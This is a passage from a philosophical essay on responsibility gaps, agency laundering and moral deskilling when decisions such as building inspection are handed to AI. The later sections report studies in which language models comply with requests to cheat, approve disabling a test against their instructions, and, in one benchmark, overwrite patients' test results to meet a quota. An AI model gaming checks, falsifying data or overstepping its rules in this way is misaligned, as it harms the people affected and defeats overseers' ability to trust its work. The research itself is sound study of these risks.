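If the flats collapse, the families can demand answers from the programmers, the testers, the people who chose the data, the head of the department and the official who signed. It is impractical to question all of them and arbitrary to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that a suitable one of them could volunteer to answer for the harm. Because she was already answerable, the families don't wrong her by turning to her first.

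Kiener is right that the families would have plenty of people to ask, and each could justify what they did themselves. The lorry driver can explain how he was driving, a programmer how she trained the model, and the head of the department why she bought it. But the families most want a justification for the decision about their building. If the official signed without looking, none of these people can say why anyone judged these particular walls to be safe, because nobody did. Whether people are *owed* a human judgement in such cases is a further question.

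### Whether we need someone to blame

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) disputes what nearly everyone else in this debate assumes, that it would be bad to lose the ability to blame people. Some philosophers defend blame because it deters wrongdoing, and others because it makes people more sensitive to moral reasons or helps a wrongdoer understand what she did. Gogoshin thinks that blame often does harm and that we can pursue its worthwhile aims in other ways. On this view, we should worry less about whether a machine is hard to control and more about the people behind it and what they want.

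Peter Königs raised a related challenge in 2022, asking those who fear responsibility gaps to say more clearly when the gaps arise and why they would matter. Gogoshin cites his point that courts can justify penalties by their effects on future conduct. A city could fine the vendor for the collapse to encourage more careful testing, whether or not the vendor deserved it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that fines may not work on a company rich enough to treat them as a business expense.

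People who already doubt that anyone ever deserves blame will find Gogoshin's argument easier to accept. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute about machines largely repeats an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment should matter to a theory of responsibility. But the sceptic's reply deals only with culpability. The families can want an explanation without wanting anyone to suffer. Even a city that cares only about preventing the next collapse must find out whose conduct needs to change, and a vendor that won't open its records obstructs that too.

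### Machines and tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People often face choices in which moral considerations conflict and no option does justice to all of them. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong someone, or at least feel that she has, whatever she does. Danaher says that people cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that it was not really tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the psychological burden. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, while handing it to a machine may reduce the total, but only if we accept that nobody will then be responsible in the usual way.

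Suppose the inspector must decide whether to close an occupied block whose walls will probably last the winter but might not, and the city has no other housing for the forty families inside. If she closes the building, some of them will sleep outside in the cold, and if she leaves it open, all of them might die. Relieving her of this choice would be a benefit even if the system chose no better than she would.

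However, someone still chose to let the system decide, and someone had to set how it weighs a night outside against a small chance of a collapse. That person has made the tragic choice in a general form. This may be easier, since she doesn't know the families and can consult others and take her time, but a city could get the same advantages without a machine by making a rule beforehand. And if she tells the families that nobody is responsible for what happened to them, she escapes the burden of the choice by leaving them with nobody to answer for it. Danaher's argument is strongest when the people affected have agreed in advance to let a machine choose, as two patients might agree to a lottery.

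### Hiding behind a system

Claims that nobody is responsible can also be dishonest. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, introduce a form of dishonesty they compare to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with legitimate income. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. He gives the decision to a committee of colleagues he knows will vote against the subject. When the teachers complain, he says it was the committee's decision.

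A person launders her agency, on their definition, when five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She brings in a process, person or organisation that helps to cause what happens.
3. She presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or relevant.
4. This obscures her own part in causing the result.
5. As a result, she fails to give an adequate account of what she is responsible for.

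The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had set up the committee because he believed in democratic decisions, he would owe his colleagues an explanation only for setting it up.

Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that Houston's school district laundered its agency when it used a statistical system called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss as ineffective. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of students' progress. But the American Statistical Association had pointed out that, according to most studies, teachers account for only a small part of the differences in test scores. Dismissed teachers also couldn't have their scores checked, because recalculating one score meant recalculating all of them. The district had chosen to treat progress as a measure of teaching, and its defence of the system drew attention away from that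 choice.

Rubel, Castro and Pham contrast this with *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a judge who had seen a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it, and ruled that courts using a score must always have such reasons. As Rubel, Castro and Pham acknowledge, a judge could still make up reasons afterwards to fit the score. But the ruling at least requires judges to give reasons that others can examine.

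They add that someone can launder her agency by appealing to a responsibility gap. If a vendor sells an inadequately tested system and says after the collapse that nobody can predict machine learning, it is using Matthias's argument to avoid a question about its testing. This gives us a reason to ask who benefits when someone claims there is a gap, though genuine gaps may still occur.

### Taking the blame for a system

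Organisations can also protect themselves by letting the nearest person take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many people blamed the operators, although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

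The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, which contributed to three deaths. One operator had failed to notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. She testified that it produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patients' safety, that she had got used to ignoring them. Investigators also found software errors, poor testing and exaggerated claims about reliability, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

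A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is harder to judge. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that almost never needed her, and people's attention predictably fails at such tasks. We can blame her and also blame the company for relying on her. An operator becomes a crumple zone when people find her at fault and stop looking for other causes.

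The official who signed the pass for the flats risks the same treatment. If a proper check of the plans takes two hours but she signs 60 passes in an eight-hour day, she has only eight minutes for each. Her signature then does almost nothing to protect the residents, but it gives the department someone to blame. Under these conditions, sign-off may be worse than full handover, even though it looks more cautious, because full handover at least makes it obvious that no human checked the building.

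### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its results correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

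These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2027 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. The EU has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The list includes decisions about welfare benefits but doesn't mention building inspection, so it might not cover the inspector's replacement.

If a city followed these rules anyway, its official would be less likely to become a crumple zone, because she would have the knowledge and authority to refuse a pass. The rules don't specify how many minutes she should have for each file, although eight hardly seems enough to count as support. They also can't solve the problem Matthias raised with his cancer system. The more thoroughly she checks each building, the less work the system saves, and a city that bought it to save work will want her to check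 less.

### Who answers for the flats

The vendor, the head of the department and the official each had a different job, so they have different things to answer for.

The vendor is responsible for how it built and tested the system, and for what it told the city. The vendor should be able to say how many of the old records involved walls like these and how the system performed on them. If it knew there were very few and did not tell the city, it is to blame for the deaths. Even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers.

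The head of the department answers for choosing the system and for the conditions in which people used it. If the vendor warned her about unusual walls and she used the system on them anyway, much of the blame moves to her. She also decided how many files the official had to sign and whether anyone else would look for mistakes. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. She could have followed this advice by sending an engineer to inspect a random sample of the buildings the system passed. Because she holds public office, she owes the residents an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, so she shouldn't have signed a contract that lets the vendor keep the reasons for the system's decisions secret.

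The official is responsible for what she could have noticed and done. If the file contained an engineer's warning and she had time to read it, she is culpable for signing. If she had only eight minutes to read the file, she had a smaller responsibility, to tell someone that she could not do the job properly.

All three may also have done well. The vendor may have tested the system on unusual walls and disclosed the results, the department may have used it only where it outperformed inspectors, and the official may have read the file carefully and found nothing wrong. In that case, nobody deserves blame for the nine deaths, just as nobody does when a building falls after a competent human inspection. The official can tell the families what she checked and why she signed. Nobody could do so if the department had let the system decide alone, which might have been reasonable given the system's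 record. A competent inspector who made the same mistake could have told the families what she saw in the walls and why she thought they would hold.

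## What people do when they can hand over a tempting decision

A developer who can't bribe the system that replaced the building inspector can still try to bribe the person who sets its goals. That person may be tempted even without a bribe if her promotion depends on how many homes the city approves. Delegation then moves the temptation from the decision about a building to the choice of instructions for the system. Economists and psychologists have studied how people behave when they give such instructions, mostly through games in which participants earn slightly more by being dishonest or selfish.

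### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. In its first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

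One group reported the rolls themselves. Everyone else had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if it shows a 2, report a 2". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

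| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal the participant set | About 15% |

In a second study, 205 people had to report the rolls themselves and another 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, regardless of how they could instruct the program, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those in the table. The effect therefore doesn't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

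The 15% figure makes the dial look slightly worse than it was, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. A participant who moved it one notch for a few extra cents counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals participants reported.

The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, since a dishonest rule is as explicit as a dishonest report. Perhaps people find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie repeatedly while looking at the die.

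### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues explain the larger drops by most people's wish to think of themselves as honest. A broad goal lets them collect the money without saying how the machine should get it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to minimise your tax bill and then looking the other way. She adds that a record of the instruction "maximize my profit" can't show whether the person meant it innocently. When participants in a later study wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some hinted at cheating. One, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

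A goal can be vague because the person setting it doesn't know what the machine will do, or because they know but don't have to say it. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues separated these two cases in an experiment with 788 people, who used a slider with seven settings (*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*). Half could preview exactly which false reports each setting would produce. Independently of this, half saw the ends of the slider labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

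The preview made no clear difference. On a scale where 7 was the most dishonest setting, people with it chose 4.28 on average and people without it chose 4.09. Those with the preview tried more settings before deciding and predicted their payments more accurately, so they hadn't ignored it. The labels had a much larger effect. With "cheating" on the slider, the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56, the share of people choosing maximum dishonesty fell from 31% to 20%, and the share choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%.

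Participants would ask for false sixes they could see in advance, as long as the slider was labelled in terms of profit, so ignorance doesn't explain why cheating was easy. That fits the results for written rules, because someone who writes "if it shows a 1, report a 6" can hardly avoid seeing what she is asking for.

A more innocent explanation is that some participants may not have thought they were cheating. Researchers who build a slider with a setting called "maximize profit" seem to be offering it as a legitimate choice, and participants did rate high settings as more permissible when they had that label. I suspect this explains part of the effect, but it isn't very reassuring, because a city's software also has official-looking settings.

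### Whether the agent refuses

A superior who wants a human subordinate to do something dishonest has to find one who is willing. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write two sets of instructions for reporting die rolls, one for a person and one for a chatbot. By their own account, the writers asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they didn't ask for more of it from machines than from people.

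Another 975 people received the instructions and could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. About half of them still refused to cheat when told to report only sixes, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with such instructions 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

Another study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. The 695 people who wrote instructions wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%, a small but reliable difference. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and machines roughly 60% to 95%. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's request that forbade false reports, but a user who wants to cheat would not add it.

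Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best current ones refuse far more often. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct. Models that anyone can download resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. The frontier models resisted less often when a teammate took the forbidden step himself and asked them only to approve it. Three times, Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a faulty software test, although its instructions prohibited any change to the tests. It refused every time switching off a check could have hurt someone.

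A department head who typed "pass these flats although the walls are weak" would therefore probably get a refusal from a leading model today. The other half of the finding doesn't depend on how good the models are, because the machines in the first two studies were simple programs that followed instructions, and the change was in how honest people were when they gave them.

### Feeling less responsible

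People may also hand over a decision because they don't want to make it alone, even if the machine contributes nothing. In an experiment in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but around 35% of participants chose it, and they gave significantly less. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as something that can bear responsibility.

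Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and the more generous ones were more likely to do so. The low giving among those who involved it is therefore probably not explained by selfish people choosing to use it. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. This suggests that the people most open to this kind of temptation are those who would feel guilty about keeping the money, since people who feel no guilt have no reason to wait for a chatbot.

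Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied delegation when participants gained nothing from either option. In two studies with 5,639 participants in total, the choice was between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some participants could leave the choice to another participant, and others could leave it to an AI. In the first study, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second, with broader German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

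The second study also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the money was real, more people delegated to the AI (29.7% vs. 25.9%) and fewer delegated to a person (15.9% vs. 20.7%). Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if the delegate was an AI, though people who dislike responsibility may be more likely to delegate in the first place.

Hüholt and Szech think that people also talk themselves into trusting the machine. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The shift is small, and people may just think harder about an AI's abilities when something depends on them. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and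 only 19% mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% mentioned responsibility. An AI seems to give people a more respectable reason for delegating, even though Hüholt and Szech had trained theirs to imitate participants who decided for themselves.

People who stay in charge of a decision can also feel less responsible for it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI blocked actions it considered unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. People left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, and they were the only group whose decisions improved. Having two, four or six actions made no difference to how responsible people felt.

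In the last round, the drone crashed whichever action participants took, yet those who had a choice of actions felt more responsible than those who had none. Feeling responsible is a poor guide to how much control someone has. A department could exploit this by giving its official a second button that does nothing, which would make her feel answerable for a result she couldn't change. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

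Responsibility can also weaken before a system makes any decisions. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval found in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022) that people chose more selfishly when an algorithm learned from many people's choices, so each person had little influence on it. An inspector is in a similar position when her records are a few of the thousands used to train the system that will replace her.

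People also have at least one incentive not to delegate. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving credit*, found that people earn larger rewards for a fair decision they make themselves than for one a human delegate makes. If the same holds for machines, a department head has a reason to keep the decisions she expects to be praised for and hand over those she expects to be blamed for.

### What small stakes leave open

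Participants in the die-roll studies could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and the loss fell on researchers they would never meet, so we can't infer that 85% of officials would set a dishonest goal for a building system. Higher stakes could make dishonesty more or less common, because a large bribe is more tempting than a few cents but a collapsed building is much harder to dismiss than a misreported die roll. Köbis and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. This suggests the task can help predict which people are more dishonest, but not how often an official will act dishonestly.

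The human agents who refused to cheat were also strangers to the people instructing them. They risked 50 cents, while an inspector who defies her superior may risk her job, so real subordinates could be more obedient. But inspectors have professional training and may go to prison for passing an unsafe building. None of the games lasted long enough to show whether people who delegate every day get used to it.

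Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants often delegated to a language model when the other players couldn't tell, and payoffs did not fall. Many people would rather not delegate. After trying the task with and without delegation, 74% of participants in the studies with written instructions said they would rather do such tasks themselves.

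We know even less about what people do outside the laboratory. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that most studies of everyday reliance on AI measure what people intend to do or say they do, and few observe them making consequential decisions.

The games compare individuals who delegate with individuals who don't, so they don't address what happens when a city hands over every decision and replaces many tempted people with a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of the city's 100 inspectors would take bribes, and that the head of the department has a 20% chance of setting a dangerously lax objective. She is four times as likely to go wrong as a randomly chosen inspector, but there is an 80% chance that the city would have no corrupt approvals. If she did go wrong, the lax objective would apply to every building.

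### The superior who only chooses a target

A head of department who wanted the weak flats to pass once had to ask the inspector in words, and the inspector could refuse or report her. With an optimising system, she only has to choose a number.

In the earlier example, a collapse scored −1,000 and a delay for repairs scored −5. The system passes a building if its chance of collapse multiplied by 1,000 is smaller than the cost of a delay:

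- With a delay at −5, it passes buildings whose chance of collapse is below 0.5%.
- With a delay at −30, it passes buildings whose chance of collapse is below 3%.

Changing −5 to −30 therefore makes the city accept risks six times as high. The head of department has not mentioned walls, and she may never learn which buildings passed because of her. She can defend the new number by pointing out that delays keep families in bad housing, and she may believe this defence. She still fits the definition of temptation if she wants the number because it will get her promoted and would, on reflection, judge it to be wrong.

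If the system is an AI agent that can handle files and run programs, she may not have to change how it scores risk. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave such agents a role, ethical or legal rules to follow, and a performance target that they could easily reach only by breaking the rules. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model decided that the other 25 test results were probably data errors and overwrote them with passing values. An agent with a quota of approvals could likewise treat the measurements of weak walls as errors and overwrite them.

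Li and colleagues ran each scenario with two prompts, one that ordered the agent to achieve the result and one that only made clear how much depended on it. Across all twelve models, agents broke the rules in 159 of 473 paired runs when given the order and in 139 when given only the incentive, a surprisingly small difference. When the models later judged their own conduct, most rated the large majority of their violations as unethical.

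The scenarios contained deliberate loopholes, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Results also varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 62.8% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of its 80. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) similarly reports that two Claude models disclosed the conflict between their task and their instructions in 238 of 240 episodes, but it cautions developers against relying on a model's statements about what it would refuse to do. A head of department who can choose the model as well as set the target could get unsafe approvals without asking for them by picking a model more likely to break the rules.

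The experiments suggest some ways to make this harder. Publishing how the system turns scores into decisions may not be enough, since Engelmann and colleagues' participants cheated just as much when they could see the false reports. The form on which the head of department enters −30 could instead require her to sign a sentence saying that the city will pass buildings with up to a 3% chance of collapse. Somebody with nothing to gain from the approvals should write that sentence, because the head of department would have a motive to describe her choice as "faster housing delivery". Residents can ask her to justify the number even though a log of her choice can't prove why she made it.

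## What happens to moral judgement that is no longer used

If a system decides which buildings pass inspection, the city will eventually employ nobody who has ever made that decision. The first half of premise 4 describes this loss of chances to make moral choices. The loss matters most if delegation spreads until few chances remain, or if people get worse at moral decisions when they stop making them.

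### From agents to patients

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, thinks delegation may well spread that far. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit, while a moral agent can also take responsibility for what it does. A baby is only a patient, and most adults are both. Danaher compares agency to a muscle and predicts that people will use it less as machines provide for them. He doesn't claim that machines will take away anyone's status as an agent.

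He argues that this would threaten basic values of liberal democracies, which protect people's liberty because people can run their own lives. To show that this is likely, he follows someone who loses one outlet for agency and looks for another.

The first loss is paid work, through which people meet others' needs and develop virtues. A basic income would replace the wages, but its recipients would receive a benefit instead of producing something. They could turn to politics and public service, but governments increasingly rely on algorithms there too. An official who cuts off someone's welfare payments on the advice of a system she can't understand or challenge is, in Danaher's phrase, little more than a "rubber stamp". Even in private life, Danaher points to apps that choose our dates and devices that keep reminding us to exercise, which replace some of the effort that used to build perseverance.

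Danaher needs all three steps because he accepts that people who lose one outlet for their agency can find others, and may even gain agency overall. If machines drove everyone's cars, for example, people could spend the time on something more important.

Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, objects to the last step. He says Danaher has shown that people will be tempted to rely too much on AI assistants, but not that most will do it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted for the rest of your life. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives. Chan thinks many people would reject a life run by assistants for the same reason. He admits that they might give in when the time came, but says it is up to Danaher to show that they would.

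Nozick's readers have to accept or refuse the whole package at once, but people will delegate to an assistant piecemeal, perhaps asking it to draft an awkward apology one week and settle a quarrel about a will the next. What people say they want is also ambiguous. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent could do for them. They were keener to delegate travel and communication than matters of health, and those who thought automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation. This supports Chan. But many participants were happy for the AI to do most of a task as long as a person had oversight or the final say, and a person can have the final say while only rubber-stamping decisions, as Danaher's official does.

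I find Danaher's argument convincing about public office but much less so about private life. An assistant can remind a man to ring his mother, but he still has to decide how honest to be with her. Most private moral decisions arise because other people need something from us, and they will still need things when machines take over paid work. The prediction that few serious occasions for moral judgement will remain is therefore unproven. It is more plausible that few people will still make life-and-death decisions about strangers, and in that case it is unclear whether anyone will be able to make them when necessary.

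### Skill and practice

Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, raises this problem about soldiers. Following Aristotle, she holds that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest. In time they learn whom to tell, when and how. This know-how is a moral skill. Virtue requires having such skill and using it reliably and for the right reasons. If autonomous weapons decide when to use force, soldiers will no longer get the practice through which they learn restraint.

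Vallor calls this moral deskilling, which Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor thinks it would be a loss even if machines made better decisions than soldiers. She compares it to the decline of handicrafts, since we would find it sad if no one could make a beautiful table, however good factory-made tables were. She considers moral skill far more valuable than craft skill.

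The comparison is a reason to keep the skill alive somewhere, but it doesn't establish how much risk other people should bear for it. Someone who values handmade furniture can buy it for herself, but she shouldn't make her guests sit on chairs that might collapse.

Vallor's argument about supervision is harder to answer. Suppose an algorithm defends a government's computer networks and needs a human officer's permission before each counterattack. This check is useful only if the officer knows what a proportionate counterattack is, and people learn this by making such decisions themselves and finding out where they went wrong. The first officers to hold the job may have learned it before the algorithm arrived, but their successors will have learned only to approve requests.

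The same thing could happen to the city's buildings department. An official who spent fifteen years as an inspector may notice that something is wrong with a pass the system proposes. When she retires, she may be replaced by someone who has never inspected a building. Charles Ess calls this danger "no-skilling", since people can't lose a skill they never acquired. The department's statistics wouldn't show the missing skill until the system failed or the city wanted to stop using it.

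A building inspector needs technical skill to judge whether a wall will hold, and moral skill to decide whether to close an occupied building when its families have nowhere else to go. She needs little of either to refuse a bribe to pass a dangerous building, because she already knows what she ought to do. Handing that decision to an optimising system would therefore deprive her of practice in resolve more than in judgement. A department would lose more moral skill by automating finely balanced moral decisions than obvious ones.

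Vallor doesn't think deskilling is inevitable. She notes that computers have also freed people from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and that a technology's effect depends on how people use it. She suggests limiting automated weapons to situations in which human judgement often fails badly, and using AI elsewhere to give soldiers better information and feedback. She doubts that simulators would be enough, because nothing serious depends on what a trainee does in them. A city could have its inspectors judge real buildings before they see the system's answer, and discuss with them where their judgement differs from the system's before any decision takes effect.

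### Doing right without knowing why

Supervision would not be a problem if the system never made a mistake. Philosophers have used such cases to ask whether something is wrong with moral deference, which means accepting a moral view because someone else holds it.

Robert Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question correctly but never gives reasons. *Okay Google, should I punch my friend?* (2019) applies the example to registering as an organ donor. You ask the app, it tells you to register, and you do. You have done the right thing but don't know why it was right, so you will have to ask again when a slightly different question comes up. This seems worse than looking up the date of a battle, although in both cases you trust a reliable source.

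In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with deferring to others on moral questions. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Deference may also harm a person's character or fail to give them moral understanding. In an earlier article, Hills described understanding why an act is wrong as a set of abilities. Someone with this understanding can follow an explanation of why the act is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly.

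Suppose the only reason an inspector has for failing a building with weak walls is that a reliable system recommends it. She can't explain the decision to the developer. If the next building has strong walls but a locked fire exit, she can't work out that it endangers people in the same way.

Deference therefore threatens the surviving version of premise 1, which locates the value in acting well for the right reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects Hills's view to Kant's requirement that people act from duty, since a person who grasps the reasons can act on them and not just on what she was told. But if the inspector defers because she cares about the residents and thinks the system knows better, she still deserves some credit for her motive, as a parent does for following a doctor's orders without understanding the drug.

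Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, worries that researchers working on moral machines value correct behaviour and leave out conscience and intention. He also imagines an all-knowing machine, MorMach, that can work out the best act for any person in any situation. Someone who obeyed it all their life would never do wrong, and would never need to understand anything in order to catch its mistakes, because it makes none. If something is still missing from that life, understanding must be valuable for its own sake.

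I think something is missing when a person acts only because MorMach told them to, though how much depends on the act. You would be disappointed to learn that a friend had visited you in hospital only because MorMach told him to. You wanted him to come because he cared about you. The residents of a block of flats don't want this kind of relationship with their building inspector. If she failed the building because MorMach told her to, they would still be safe, and few would feel let down.

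The philosopher David Enoch defends deference on similar grounds. If you know that someone else is more likely to be right about a serious moral question, relying on your own judgement makes you more likely to wrong other people. Taking that risk so that the decision is fully your own would be self-indulgent. The people you wrong will care much more about what you did to them than about how well you understood it.

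We also defer to wise people without shame. Karen Jones describes Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative and is bad at noticing sexism. The women he lives with sometimes object to an applicant for reasons he can't see. He has learned that their judgement is good, so he trusts it, and it would be arrogant of him not to. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) concludes more generally that depending on reliable moral advice may be less than ideal without being bad. Ignoring the advice wouldn't give Peter any more understanding.

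Even so, Sreenivasen (2023) points out that defenders of deference usually agree it has an objection to overcome. The examples suggest the objection is that deference, though a reasonable response to one's own limits, becomes a fault when it is a way of not caring about them. Peter is right to trust the women today, but we would think less of him if he lived with them for ten years and never tried to see what they saw.

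Real machines also differ from MorMach in where their answers come from. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) describes a "Moral Decision Machine" that searches a huge database of past human decisions for a situation that matches the present one in every relevant way, and does what the human did. Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons but can't be responsible, because it depends on deference. Someone who follows it defers to a stranger, who may have judged badly that day. Gudmunsen also accepts that the machine's moral reasons may sometimes be out of date, as a time traveller's would be.

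### A world without moral struggle

A machine that repeats old decisions might stop people from finding out that those decisions were wrong. Lily Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, considers whether moral progress would end in a "moral Shangri-La", where technology has made good conduct effortless. In this imagined world, a course of treatment stops you liking the taste of meat. A drug called Empathico lets you imagine thousands of earthquake victims as individuals, so you give generously. When you start typing a spiteful email, your computer releases a faint smell of apple pie and suggests a yoga break.

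What has gone is moral struggle. Frank uses the term broadly, for weakness of will, guilt and worrying about what to do. It includes the distress of nurses who know what a patient needs but can't provide it because of hospital rules or a lack of time. The earlier question was whether struggle earns a person more praise. Frank asks whether it helps people discover new values or notice harms that they had overlooked, and she considers four ways in which it might:

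- Guilt can make people reflect. Someone who cancels on a friend at the last minute may start to think about what friendship requires.
- Distress can make them act. Some nurses become whistleblowers, although others become numb or leave the profession.
- People who wrestle with a hard problem may come up with new answers, as leaders of nonviolent resistance did.
- Struggle prevents complacency, because people who find goodness easy may assume that they and their institutions can't get any better.

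Frank rejects the worry mainly because she thinks progress can happen without struggle. If technology handles routine matters, such as reminding a doctor to greet her patient warmly, the doctor has more energy to decide whether a patient with mild dementia is competent to refuse treatment. Behaving well in one respect can also make people notice similar cases. In Frank's example, growing acceptance of gay and bisexual people in the United States gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people. She adds that less inner conflict would probably mean less stress, which on some moral theories is itself an improvement. A defender of Shangri-La could also reply that it has no room for progress because it is already as good as possible, though Frank finds this overly optimistic.

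Frank partly relies on the theory that self-control is a limited resource that gets used up, but when 23 laboratories tested the theory together in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. In her American example, gay people and their families had to fight for decades before others found acceptance easy, so the example shows only that progress can spread without much struggle once it has begun.

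The larger problem is that Frank assumes the technology gets morality right. Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to send Jim back into slavery, and a device that helped people live up to their convictions would have helped him do it. Frank deliberately excludes such cases because she wants to know whether we would lose anything even if the technology worked perfectly, and her answer is fair on those terms. But people who build real devices will have some false moral beliefs, as people always have, and their users' discomfort is one of the few ways to find out which beliefs are false.

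Frank leaves open whether struggle has some other value. She also considers the objection that people in Shangri-La might not know they were acting well, or might not do so for its own sake. She suggests that users could be periodically reminded of their devices' purpose, and that the devices could serve as training aids until good conduct became a habit, which would make them more like a teacher and less like MorMach.

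### Whether judgement declines

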